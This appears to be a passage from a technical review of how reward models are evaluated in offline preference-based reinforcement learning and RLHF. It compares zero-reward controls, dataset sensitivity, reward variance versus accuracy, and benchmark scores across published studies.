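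The number of seeds can also change how much the reward appears to matter. When Li and colleagues tuned PSPI on hopper-medium-expert with random labels, the best settings averaged 101.1 over two seeds. The same settings averaged 58.8 over ten new seeds. The score with true rewards was 108.9, so the labels appear to hardly matter on the two tuning seeds but to matter a great deal on the ten new ones. Picking the best of several settings on two seeds favours lucky runs, so a test of sensitivity to the reward needs fresh seeds.

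### What the positive-bias estimate measures

Li and colleagues propose a number to summarise such results. Let $\hat J^\star$ be an estimate of the best possible return, and let the other terms be the true returns of policies trained on the three kinds of wrong label. Then

$$\text{estimated positive bias}=\frac{\hat J^\star}{\max\big\{\hat J^\star-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}},J_{\text{negated}}),\;0\big\}}$$

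If the best possible return is 100 and the worst of the three policies has a return of 80, the estimate is 100 / (100 − 80) = 5. The estimate rises to 20 if the worst policy's return is 95, and is infinite if that return is 100 or more. With ATAC, the estimate is infinite on hopper-expert and walker2d-expert.

The estimate follows the definition of positive data bias, which uses the most harmful labels in a class. This suits someone who wants a working policy and worries about bad labels, but it has two faults as a way to judge a reward model.

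It uses the worst wrong label, which is often the negated reward. Negated rewards are misleading but still informative, since flipping the sign recovers the true reward exactly. An evaluator needs to know how well a policy can do when the labels contain no information about the task, and the best score among the trivial labels measures this. If all-zero labels give 81 and a reward model also gives 81, the result is no evidence for the reward model, however badly the negated labels do.

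The estimate also leaves out the score with the true reward. When an algorithm fails with every reward label, the estimate is close to 1, as it is for data with almost no helpful bias. The failure could therefore be mistaken for evidence that the reward matters.

Both faults appear in the HalfCheetah results. The table takes 100 as the best possible score and counts zeros and random labels as trivial.

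| Algorithm and dataset | True reward | Best trivial label | Worst wrong label | Estimated bias | True minus best trivial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC, medium-expert | 91.5 | 46.4 | 41.0 | 1.7 | 45.1 |
| CQL, medium-expert | 75.2 | 81.2 | 42.4 | 1.7 | −6.0 |
| ATAC, random | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| CQL, random | 30.7 | 1.0 | −5.4 | 0.9 | 29.7 |

The first two rows have the same estimated bias, but only ATAC could reveal a good reward model on that dataset. The last two rows also have nearly equal estimates, but only CQL could reveal a good reward model there. The difference in the last column is therefore more useful to an evaluator than the estimated bias. The degradation percentage of Shin and colleagues is based on a similar difference.

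### Can the data alone predict it?

Training policies on trivial labels takes time, so a measure computed from the recordings would help. Li and colleagues leave the search for one to future work. Measures proposed by other researchers mostly predict how well a policy trained with the true reward will do, but we also need to know how much better it will do than a policy trained on trivial labels.

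In *Measuring Data Quality for Dataset Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2021) subtract a dataset's average return from its best return and divide the result by the average. If the best return is 90 and the average is 45, the measure is 1, meaning that a learner might double the average. They combine this with an estimate of how random the recorded actions are. On 28 benchmark datasets, the return-based measure agreed fairly well with the improvement that offline algorithms achieved. But a learner can improve on its data without using the reward, as ATAC did on hopper-medium.

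In *Expert or Not?*, Asadulaev, Karray and Takac (2025) measure how far the recorded actions are from random ones, taking into account a Q-function fitted to the recorded behaviour. The measure takes about ten minutes to compute on an ordinary graphics card and closely follows the average score of seven algorithms on D4RL. It has almost the same value for halfcheetah-medium-expert (1,131) and halfcheetah-expert (1,186), and the seven algorithms average 80.0 and 80.4 on them. Yet in Li and colleagues' experiments, ATAC scored 45.1 points higher with the true reward than with the best trivial label on the first dataset, and only 1.6 points higher on the second.

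Coverage is a more promising predictor, because broader data gives a learner more ways to stay within it, so the reward labels have more influence on what it learns. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang, 2025) studied job scheduling, where a policy assigns operations to machines to finish them all as early as possible. All recordings of a given problem have the same length, so there is no length bias. Datasets with more distinct state-action pairs led the paper's conservative algorithm to produce schedules closer to the best known ones (a rank correlation of −0.95 between the number of pairs and the distance from those schedules). The average quality of the recordings did not predict the algorithm's performance (0.16).

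The reward normally penalizes each step by the time it adds to the schedule. They also trained on a damaged version in which every nonzero penalty became 1. The policy trained on random schedules went from 11.6% above the best known finishing time to 20.5%, while the policy trained on schedules from a genetic algorithm, which have less coverage, went from 11.9% to 17.6%. One would expect the larger increase for random schedules if coverage increases sensitivity, but four seeds are too few to establish the difference, and the damaged reward still showed which steps caused a delay. IQL did not do better with random data, so coverage may predict different things for different algorithms. Counting distinct pairs would also help little with Hopper, because its continuous states almost never repeat.

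Another shortcut is to compare an offline algorithm with behaviour cloning on the same data. *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this in artificial tasks with a known best policy, adding controlled amounts of noise to the recorded behaviour. Cloning imitated the degraded data, while IQL filtered out poor actions and did better than the policy that produced the recordings. The comparison is a reasonable guide to what the reward contributes for IQL, which turns into cloning when the rewards are zero, but it can be badly wrong for ATAC. On hopper-medium, ATAC beat cloning by 31.5 points with true rewards and by 40.7 with zero rewards.

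Zhou and Biyik (September 2026) note that how useful policy return is as a metric depends heavily on the dataset. They train two reference policies for every task, one on true rewards and one on zeros, instead of trying to predict sensitivity to the reward from the data. At the 5.5 hours per run that Li and colleagues report, training ten seeds with zero rewards would take 55 hours of machine time for each dataset and algorithm, and would need no preference labels.

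## Datasets built so that the reward matters

Training a second policy on zero rewards shows whether a dataset can test a reward model, but it doesn't improve the dataset. Some researchers have instead built datasets and tasks on which uninformative reward labels should produce bad policies. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, recorded new datasets in Meta-World and the DeepMind Control Suite. Shin and colleagues designed tasks that no recorded trajectory completes.

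### Replay buffers stopped halfway

Choi and colleagues trained soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns by acting in the simulator, on the true reward of eight Meta-World tasks. They saved all the experience from three training runs, and stopped training when the learner succeeded in roughly half of its attempts. They checked only every 50,000 steps, so the success rate at stopping ranged from 32% to 78%. In the Control Suite, they stopped about halfway to the return at which training levels off.

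They then trained IQL on each dataset with the true reward and with the three wrong labels Li and colleagues used. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over six seeds.

| Task | Learner's success when recording stopped | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| box-close | 46.0 | 93.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| sweep | 32.0 | 98.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| lever-pull | 78.0 | 98.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
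| button-press-topdown | 47.0 | 88.3 | 12.1 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| drawer-open | 61.3 | 100.0 | 25.7 | 22.3 | 0.0 |
| dial-turn | 49.3 | 75.4 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 2.4 |
| button-press-topdown-wall | 36.0 | 56.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| sweep-into | 55.3 | 78.8 | 24.7 | 23.4 | 0.1 |

The gap is smallest on sweep-into, where the true reward still beats the best trivial label by 54 points. With the same algorithm on D4RL's hopper-medium, random labels did slightly better than the true reward.

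When all rewards are set to zero, IQL imitates the learner's whole history, including its early failures. Because standard Meta-World episodes have a fixed length, staying within the data would not favour the successful attempts. The learner's success when recording stopped does not reliably predict how well IQL does with zero rewards. The lever-pull learner was the most successful at that point, yet IQL with zero rewards reaches 1.3% on lever-pull and 25.7% on drawer-open.

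For three tasks, Choi and colleagues also built a second kind of dataset by mixing 600 trajectories. Only 100 come from an expert at the task, and half of those have the objects and goals in other positions. Another 100 come from an expert at a different task, 200 from a random policy, and 200 from a policy that acts randomly half the time. Success was between 65% and 85% with the true reward and never exceeded 5% with wrong labels. The screening on the Control Suite also showed clear gaps. On walker-walk, the return was 839.6 with the true reward, 234.1 with random labels and 189.6 with zeros.

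All of this screening used IQL, so the gaps might be smaller with a more pessimistic algorithm.

### What happened to earlier methods

On this data, Choi and colleagues compared their method, LiRE, with several published ones. The simplest baseline uses the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a small network to individual pairs of segments. Preference Transformer replaces the small network with a transformer that takes a segment's history into account. Shin and colleagues' OPRL collects labels for the pairs on which several reward models disagree most.

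LiRE and an earlier method, SeqRank, rank segments. LiRE asks the judge to compare a new segment with one in the middle of a ranked list, then repeats this in the upper or lower half until it finds the right place. In a list of seven ranks this takes at most three answers. Every pair in the finished list becomes training data, including pairs that the judge never compared. Each answer yields about 11 pairs on average, but 500 answers cover only about 240 segments, compared with 1,000 when each comparison uses two new segments.

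The next table gives success rates with 500 labels. The judge is a program that compares true rewards over 25 steps and declares a tie when the totals are close.

| Task | Zero rewards | Plain model | Preference Transformer | OPRL | SeqRank | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| box-close | 0.5 | 10.3 | 0.3 | 4.7 | 13.2 | 51.5 |
| sweep | 0.2 | 79.8 | 43.1 | 94.1 | 83.4 | 77.5 |
| lever-pull | 1.3 | 50.5 | 82.4 | 54.7 | 95.7 | 95.7 |
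| button-press-topdown | 12.1 | 9.6 | 22.9 | 12.1 | 17.6 | 67.2 |
| drawer-open | 25.7 | 98.1 | 88.7 | 94.1 | 99.5 | 99.4 |
| dial-turn | 16.1 | 50.2 | 68.7 | 54.3 | 65.6 | 79.1 |
| button-press-topdown-wall | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 79.1 |
| sweep-into | 24.7 | 24.8 | 20.5 | 25.9 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
| Average | 10.3 | 40.4 | 40.9 | 42.5 | 50.3 | 74.8 |

On average, Preference Transformer and OPRL barely improve on the plain model. DPPO and IPL, which learn a policy from preferences without a reward model, do much worse, averaging 15.2 and 23.8. Choi and colleagues conclude that existing methods are rarely better than the plain model on their data.

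The zero-reward column shows where learned rewards do little or no better than no reward, which a comparison among methods would miss. On sweep-into, the plain model, OPRL and SeqRank all score within about a point of zeros, and Preference Transformer scores below them. A policy can reach a 25% success rate on this task without any reward, so that score is not evidence of partial learning. The plain model also does no better than zeros on either button-press task.

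The best method depends on both the task and the dataset. OPRL scores highest on sweep, at 94.1, while LiRE scores 77.5, slightly below the plain model. On the mixed box-close data, DPPO succeeds 41.0% of the time and LiRE 25.3%, but on the replay data DPPO succeeds 10.2% of the time and LiRE 51.5%. The true reward works well on both datasets, so a ranking of methods may not transfer between datasets even when both are sensitive to the reward.

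The table's entry for OPRL on lever-pull is doubtful because Choi and colleagues report a success rate of 54.7% in their main results and 96.0% in an appendix, apparently for the same settings. Using the appendix figure would raise OPRL's average from 42.5 to 47.7.

### The score function and the length of training

LiRE differs from the plain model in a second way. The Bradley-Terry formula passes each segment's total reward through an exponential function before comparing the two. LiRE uses the totals directly:

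$$P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)=\frac{\hat R(\sigma_1)}{\hat R(\sigma_1)+\hat R(\sigma_2)}$$

The linear version requires positive totals, so the network's output for each step lies between 0 and 2. For segments with totals of 4 and 3, the exponential version gives a probability of 0.73 and the linear version gives 4/7, or 0.57. Multiplying both totals by ten leaves the linear probability unchanged, but adding 30 to each changes it to 34/67, or 0.51. Under the linear version, comparisons between segments of equal length therefore determine the zero point of the reward scale but not its unit.

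To fit the same preferences, the linear version has to spread the best segments further apart. If exponential training gives three segments totals of 1, 2 and 3, linear training needs totals proportional to $e^1$, $e^2$ and $e^3$, or about 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. The upper gap is then almost three times the lower one, instead of equal to it. Choi and colleagues suggest that this helps the policy distinguish the best behaviour from merely good behaviour.

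Switching to the linear function raises the plain model from 50.2 to 77.3 on dial-turn and from 24.8 to 49.7 on sweep-into, but only from 10.3 to 11.3 on box-close. On box-close, training the plain model with the exponential function for 5,000 passes through the labels instead of 300 raises it from 10.3 to 31.8.

The averages over all eight tasks show how these choices interact with LiRE's ranked lists.

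| Labels | 300 passes, exponential | 300 passes, linear | 5,000 passes, exponential | 5,000 passes, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| separate pairs | 40.4 | 53.7 | 56.7 | – |
| ranked lists | 45.9 | 74.8 | 74.6 | 81.0 |

After 300 passes with the exponential function, the lists add about 5 points. An evaluator with only those two numbers would conclude that ranking segments is hardly worth the trouble. After 5,000 passes, the lists add 18 points with the same function. The advantage of the linear function for ranked lists shrinks from 29 points to about 6. (The last average is less certain, because Choi and colleagues print an identical mean and spread for the two button-press tasks, which may be a copying error.)

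These changes should affect return, since each produces a different reward model. But a low score is hard to explain. Choi and colleagues write that existing methods cannot properly learn many of the tasks even with a large number of labels, and doubling the labels from 500 to 1,000 raises the plain model's average by only 3 points, to 43.8. However, training longer on the original 500 raises it by 16 points, so much of the failure came from stopping training too early.

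Results for the same plain model also vary between groups. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* reports 29.1% for it on box-close with 500 labels, almost three times the figure of Choi and colleagues. Its scores for the true reward, Preference Transformer, DPPO and IPL match theirs almost exactly, so they probably come from the same runs. If so, the paper compares a new run of the baseline with old runs of the other methods, and on box-close the two baseline runs differ by more than most of the methods do.

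The judge's behaviour can also change the ranking. *CLARIFY* (2025) proposes a way to pick comparisons with clear answers, and its simulated judge skips pairs of segments whose returns are close. With this judge, LiRE reaches only 3.6% on box-close, and OPRL beats it on sweep-into by 61.0 to 57.5. With the judge of Choi and colleagues, LiRE led OPRL on sweep-into by 49.1 to 25.9. Other settings may also differ between the two papers.

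How rewards are processed before policy training can also matter. Choi and colleagues rescale all rewards in a dataset, both learned and true, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. This makes the overall scale irrelevant, but a single extreme output can squeeze all the others into a narrow range. Zhou and Biyik normalise rewards and cut off values above 10. Two groups could therefore start from the same reward model but train their policies on different numbers.

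### Tasks that no recording completes

Shin and colleagues kept existing kinds of recordings and changed what the policy has to do. One author compared short clips of a ball's random journeys in D4RL's open maze and preferred those that fitted a counter-clockwise orbit. No recording contains a complete orbit, so a policy can produce one only by joining pieces of different journeys. From the same data, they trained other policies to orbit clockwise, trace a "2" or a "Z", and stay near the top. In a walled maze, 25 comparisons were enough to train a policy that moves the ball to its goal by a longer route, avoiding a forbidden region.

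The evidence for these behaviours is pictures of the resulting paths. All six participants in the pilot study taught the ball to orbit, and Shin and colleagues describe the results as nearly identical to their own, but they report no score for the orbits. A picture can show that a policy orbits, but it is much less useful for deciding which of two reward models produced the better orbit.

They do give numbers for CartPole, in which a cart slides along a track with a pole hinged to it. They recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions, each lasting 200 steps whatever the pole did, so episode length carries no information. From this one dataset they trained one policy to balance the pole and two to spin it like a windmill, one in each direction. The table gives the average number of steps on which the target behaviour occurs with the cart in view.

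| Behaviour | Random recordings | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| balancing | 23 | 111 |
| spinning clockwise | 71 | 128 |
| spinning counter-clockwise | 72 | 190 |

The two spinning tasks serve as controls for each other. One policy spins the pole counter-clockwise for 190 of 200 steps, so it can spin it clockwise for at most 10, while the other policy spins it clockwise for 128. The recordings favour neither direction, so the preferences must account for most of the difference. This is good evidence that the labels matter, even without a policy trained with every reward set to zero.

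It is weaker evidence about how good the reward models are. Random actions already spin the pole in either direction for more than a third of an episode, so the clockwise policy improves on its data by a factor of only 1.8. The two tasks are mirror images and the recordings are almost symmetrical, yet the clockwise policy scores 62 steps lower than the other. Either the reward model or the policy training must have been worse for the clockwise task, but the count doesn't show which. The count also ignores speed, although the judge was supposed to prefer the fastest spin.

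Open-ended tasks have no reward formula for, say, a good orbit or a good "Z", so nobody can train a reference policy on the true reward. Without that reference, when the policy trained on the learned reward fails, it is hard to tell whether the reward model is wrong or the offline algorithm could not combine segments of the recorded trajectories.

### What papers from 2025 and 2026 use

Eight papers on offline learning from preferences give a limited view of current practice. Four of them still use D4RL's walking robots:

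- Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, combine several reward networks to cope with annotators who disagree. They use six datasets for the walking robots, two D4RL mazes and five Meta-World tasks.
- *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) uses eight D4RL datasets. It reports the correlation between learned and true rewards as well as the return, which gives a check that doesn't depend on training a policy.
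- *Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses human and simulated labels for D4RL's walking robots and its Adroit hand.
- *OPRIDE* (2026) uses Meta-World together with hopper-medium, hopper-medium-expert and walker2d-medium.

Three other papers try to use data on which policies trained with wrong rewards fail. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* and *CLARIFY* use the datasets of Choi and colleagues. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* uses 16 Control Suite tasks, though it also includes the Adroit pen task.

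In the eighth paper, Zhou and Biyik report reference scores for policies trained with zero rewards and with true rewards. On most tasks, the scores for learned rewards fall between the two. Yuan and colleagues report no zero-reward control, and the main results of the three papers on finding more sensitive data don't include one either.

Citing an earlier screening does not fully replace a new one. *CLARIFY* describes the data of Choi and colleagues as proven suitable for reward learning, but three of the nine tasks it uses do not appear in Choi and colleagues' screening results. On one of these, handle-pull-side, a policy trained with the plain reward model succeeds 79.7% of the time, and one trained with the true reward succeeds 99.3% of the time. Without a score for a policy trained with every reward set to zero, we can't tell how much of the 79.7% is due to the reward model. *Adversarial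 Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* uses screened tasks, but it trains its policies with its own conservative algorithm, and the screening covered only IQL.

Yuan and colleagues report no control trained without rewards, but older results from Li and colleagues can stand in for one. Yuan and colleagues' plain reward model scores 69.9 on halfcheetah-medium-expert, 35.0 on halfcheetah-medium-replay and 27.5 on hopper-medium-replay. Li and colleagues' behaviour cloning, which uses no rewards, scored 67.9, 35.9 and 26.7 on the same datasets. The two groups' settings may differ, but the plain model may well have contributed almost nothing. The full PrefMoE model scores 83.7, 56.3 and 85.8, far enough above cloning to suggest that its rewards contain information about the task.

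Yuan and colleagues say the plain model scores low on the replay data because it rates each step in isolation, while the preferences depend on longer patterns. That may be part of the reason, but D4RL's true reward for these robots also depends on each step in isolation, so the restriction alone doesn't rule out a good reward model. A comparison with a policy trained with every reward set to zero would have shown whether the model had learned too little or nothing.

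In the Control Suite results of *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, five earlier methods have average returns between 232.5 and 253.8 on the four Walker tasks, although they learn from preferences in very different ways. The paper's own method averages 762.9 from the same recordings. The five may have learned equally poor rewards, or their policy training may have produced about the same behaviour whatever the reward labels were. Training policies with the same offline algorithm, once with every reward set to zero and once with the true reward, would help decide between these explanations.

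## Equal policy returns from unequal reward models

Two very different reward models can train policies with the same return, even on a dataset where the reward affects how well the trained policy performs. The five learning methods that Zhou and Biyik compared tied on policy return, although they differ clearly in how well they predict held-out preferences.

### Five methods, one level of return

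All five methods fit a small neural network to comparisons and use their uncertainty about the network's weights to choose the next comparison. They differ in how they represent that uncertainty. DeepEnsemble trains five separate networks. Dropout trains one network and makes variants of it by switching off random parts. Laplace puts a bell curve around the trained weights, and LLMCMC samples many versions of the last layer. PreferenceEKF, which Zhou and Biyik propose, tracks 200 numbers that control the whole network and updates them after every answer.

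Each method starts with 8 labelled comparisons and then queries 60 more, and the simulated judge mislabels 5 to 15% of them. Zhou and Biyik score each method by the average log-likelihood of 3,000 held-out preferences per task. A perfect predictor would score 0 and a coin toss −0.69. Over 12 D4RL tasks and 12 seeds, PreferenceEKF scored higher than DeepEnsemble, Dropout and Laplace by margins very unlikely to be due to chance, and roughly the same as LLMCMC. In a smaller experiment with three seeds and five sampled networks per method, Dropout did worse than a coin toss at −0.77, while DeepEnsemble scored −0.52 and PreferenceEKF −0.22.

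To train policies, Zhou and Biyik label every transition with the average reward of the sampled networks and run IQL with five seeds. The policies from all five methods converge to similar average returns over the 12 tasks, close to that of a policy trained on the true reward. Zhou and Biyik don't claim that their method leads to better policies, and they note that other researchers have also found only a weak link between how well a reward model predicts preferences and how well a policy trained on it performs.

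Following Shin and colleagues, they mark the scores of two reference policies on each task's plot, with "GT" for the policy trained on the true (ground-truth) reward and "Zero" for the one trained on all-zero rewards. They say the metric's usefulness depends on the dataset, because an offline algorithm given only expert demonstrations will largely ignore the rewards and act like behavioural cloning, and it is hard to train a good policy from purely random behaviour.

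### What could produce the tie

At least five explanations fit a tie between reward models, and each suggests a different test.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The dataset makes the reward irrelevant | The Zero policy does as well as the GT policy |
| All five reward models are good enough | Returns fall once the reward models are deliberately made worse |
| The models differ only in ways that leave the best policy unchanged | Rescaling each model's outputs closes the gap in likelihood |
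| Normalising and clipping the rewards removes the differences | Returns differ when training uses the raw outputs |
| Five seeds are too few | Differences appear with more seeds |

The plots can show whether the first explanation holds for each task. Where the Zero line is clearly below the GT line, IQL's return on that dataset depends on the reward. But Zhou and Biyik plot these results without printing the values, and they say that Zero is usually the lower bound but not how far below GT it is. The gap probably varies a lot between tasks, since in Li and colleagues' IQL results it was 2.5 points on walker2d-expert and 38.3 on halfcheetah-medium-expert.

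Averaging returns over tasks makes differences between reward models harder to see. If one reward model beats another by 10 points on six tasks, and the return on six others does not depend on the reward, the average difference is only 5 points. Averaging raw returns also gives more weight to tasks with larger returns. A 10% difference on HalfCheetah, where an expert's return is about 12,000, outweighs a doubling of the return in a small maze.

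Where the GT and Zero lines are far apart and the learned rewards all come close to GT, the reward models may be good enough. This could include a model whose log-likelihood is no better than a coin toss's, because log-likelihood measures confidence as well as ranking. Suppose a reward model ranks the right segment higher in 80% of comparisons, and the margin between the two segments is always the same. With a margin of 1.39, it assigns a probability of 0.8 to the segment it ranks higher, and its average log-likelihood is −0.50. Tripling all its outputs raises the probability to 0.985 but lowers the log-likelihood to −0.85, because each mistake is penalised much more heavily. The tripled model's log-likelihood is worse than a coin toss's (−0.69), although it ranks every pair of segments exactly as the original does.

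Differences in confidence may explain some of the gap in Zhou and Biyik's results. PreferenceEKF and LLMCMC, the two methods with the highest likelihoods, also had the smallest calibration errors, so their stated probabilities were closest to the actual frequencies. To find out how much confidence contributes, one could multiply each model's outputs by a constant fitted on separate comparisons. Any remaining gap would reflect differences in ranking.

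The five methods differ mainly in how they represent uncertainty, and averaging the rewards before policy training removes that difference too. Suppose one method samples two networks, one scoring the first segment of a pair 3 points above the second and the other scoring it 1 point below, while another method's two networks both score it 1 point above. The first method gives the first segment an average probability of 0.61 and the second gives it 0.73, so their likelihoods differ. But the average margin is 1 for both, and if the average rewards also agree on every transition, the policy learner gets identical labels.

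Normalisation then removes any remaining difference in scale, and also any constant added to every reward if it subtracts the mean. Clipping is a less likely cause of the equal returns, because if normalisation gives the rewards a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, at most 1% of the transitions can lie above the cut-off of 10. Checking the correlation between the processed labels from different reward models takes little compute and no policy training. If the correlation is close to 1, the labels used to train the policy barely differ between the models.

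The individual plots can't separate these last three explanations, because all three predict learned rewards that cluster near GT. Five seeds per task are also too few to rule out moderate differences between the methods. The pooled average is steadier because it uses 60 runs, but differences in opposite directions on different tasks can cancel out.

A tie in policy returns can still be useful to someone who needs a policy for one of these tasks. Learning the reward took about 12 minutes with PreferenceEKF and 13 hours with LLMCMC. If the policies are equally good, the faster method is the obvious choice, even if the reward models are not equally accurate.

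### When a perfectly accurate reward trains slowly

Equal policy returns from unequal reward models are compatible with the premise that better reward models give better policies if the test was too coarse to show the difference. Experiments on language models test this premise more directly, because researchers have trained the same language model with many different reward models.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy is a language model that writes an output for a given prompt, and the reward model scores the whole output. A *policy gradient* algorithm such as PPO, RLOO or GRPO samples outputs from the current model, then makes those that scored above average more likely and the rest less likely. This is online learning because the model keeps producing new outputs during training and isn't limited to a fixed dataset.

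Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a language model more slowly than an inaccurate one. By accuracy they mean the share of output pairs that the reward model puts in the right order. The other quantity they use is *reward variance*, which is how much the reward varies among the outputs the language model is likely to produce for a prompt $x$:

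$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[\hat r(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(\hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Suppose a language model produces outputs A and B each about half the time, and output C once in 10,000 attempts. The true rewards are 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. Two reward models score them as follows.

| | A | B | C | Pairs in the right order | Reward variance |
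|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 1 | 0.98 | −1 | 3 of 3 | 0.0005 |
| Second model | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 1.0 |

In the simplest version of such a policy, each output has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Policy gradient changes the logit at a rate equal to the output's probability times its advantage over the average reward. For A, this rate is about 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 under the first model and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 under the second. Training on the second model therefore initially raises A's logit a hundred times as fast, even though that model makes a ranking error and both models use the same range of scores. This is because nearly all of the first model's range separates an output that almost never occurs from the others.

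The general argument has four steps.

1. When the reward variance is low, the gradient is small, because the likely outputs all have nearly the same advantage.
2. A small gradient at the start would not matter much if it could grow quickly. Razin and colleagues show that it can't, because the higher derivatives are small as well.
3. The policy therefore changes slowly, and so does its average reward under any reward function, including the true one. The time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the average reward variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long.
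4. Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards. One can squeeze the rewards of all likely outputs together without changing their order, which keeps the accuracy at 100% and makes training as slow as one likes.

An inaccurate reward model can still train the policy quickly if it gives one good output a much higher reward than everything else. The proof of this claim uses a simple policy with one logit per output. All the proofs assume exact gradients, while real training estimates them from samples.

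Razin and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, in which they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on several reward functions. Another reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward. Five of the reward functions were learned from different mixtures of comparisons of the language model's own outputs and comparisons of outputs from elsewhere. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by shrinking the differences between the true reward's values. The table shows three of the learned models, the true reward and its low-variance version, all normalised to the same scale.

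| Reward function | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own outputs (%) | Accuracy on other outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the model's own outputs | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Learned from an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Learned from other outputs | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the learned models worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own outputs. Its correlation with a combination of variance and accuracy was 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward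 models, one of them built to demonstrate the effect, so they illustrate the theorem but do not estimate how often accuracy is misleading in practice.

The ranking also depends on when training stops. With enough training on a learned reward, the true reward levels off before the learned reward does and may fall, because the policy exploits the reward model's errors. Stopping early may favour a less accurate reward model with high variance, while training for longer may favour a more accurate one.

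High variance is not enough either. In a second experiment with four publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own reward for every language model tested, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward did not rise to match. The best of the four also differed between language models. Reward variance depends on which outputs a language model is likely to produce, and a reward model can give clearly different rewards to one language model's usual answers but nearly equal rewards to another's.

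Offline training can also produce similar policies from a zero reward and from a reward model that ranks actions correctly but barely separates them. IQL clones the dataset's actions with weights $\exp(\beta A)$, where $A$ is the advantage, and Zhou and Biyik set $\beta$ to 3. If two actions have advantages of 0.01 and −0.01, their weights are 1.03 and 0.97, so the policy is close to plain cloning, which is what a zero reward gives. If the advantages are 0.5 and −0.5, IQL weights the better action about 20 times as heavily.

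### Errors that help

Some errors in a reward model can even speed up learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves this for policies that start out much more likely to give a mediocre answer than the best one. Suppose the best answer has a probability of 0.01 and a reward of 1, a mediocre answer has a probability of 0.3 and a reward of 0.8, and all other answers have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. In the simplest case, where training on one answer doesn't affect the others, the mediocre answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.37 and the best answer's at 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014. The policy can then settle on the mediocre answer and take a very long time to leave it.

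If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, that answer's logit falls slightly while the best answer's rises at a rate of 0.020, so the policy moves straight towards the best answer. Shang and colleagues show that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best answer's initial probability is low enough.

Other errors do little harm. If a reward model ranks a bad answer above a good one but gives both less than the policy's average reward, training will usually still discourage the bad answer. Shang and colleagues therefore define a *harm-aware* accuracy, which ignores ranking errors when all the worse answers score below that average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and checked how well different versions of accuracy predicted the gain in true reward. The harm-aware versions usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy, but their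 correlation with it stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

### What benchmark scores predict

People choosing a reward model for a language model usually look at its score on a benchmark of ranked answers. Whether that score predicts anything depends on how they use the reward model.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for reward models from 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. They compared these scores with how well the reward models performed in two uses.

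The first is best-of-N sampling, which does not train the language model. The language model generates 16 answers and the reward model selects one. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with average performance on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. A close relationship is expected because selecting the best answer is almost the same task as the benchmark. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling, which is not true of policy gradient training.

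The second use is training with PPO. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same language model, which initially averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Weak reward models gave worse results, but reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that scored near 60.3, the score of a comparable model trained directly on preferences. Much as in Zhou and Biyik's experiments, a large difference in reward model accuracy made little difference to the policy. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint across a variety of settings for each reward model, which may also have narrowed the differences.

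The plateau held only for reward models closely related to the language model being trained. When Malik and colleagues used a reward model built from a different starting model, performance dropped sharply, and some of the top scorers on the benchmark often failed to improve the language model. Training the reward model on different prompts from those used in PPO also lowered performance. They repeated the runs with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model and found the same gap. They advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own language model, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

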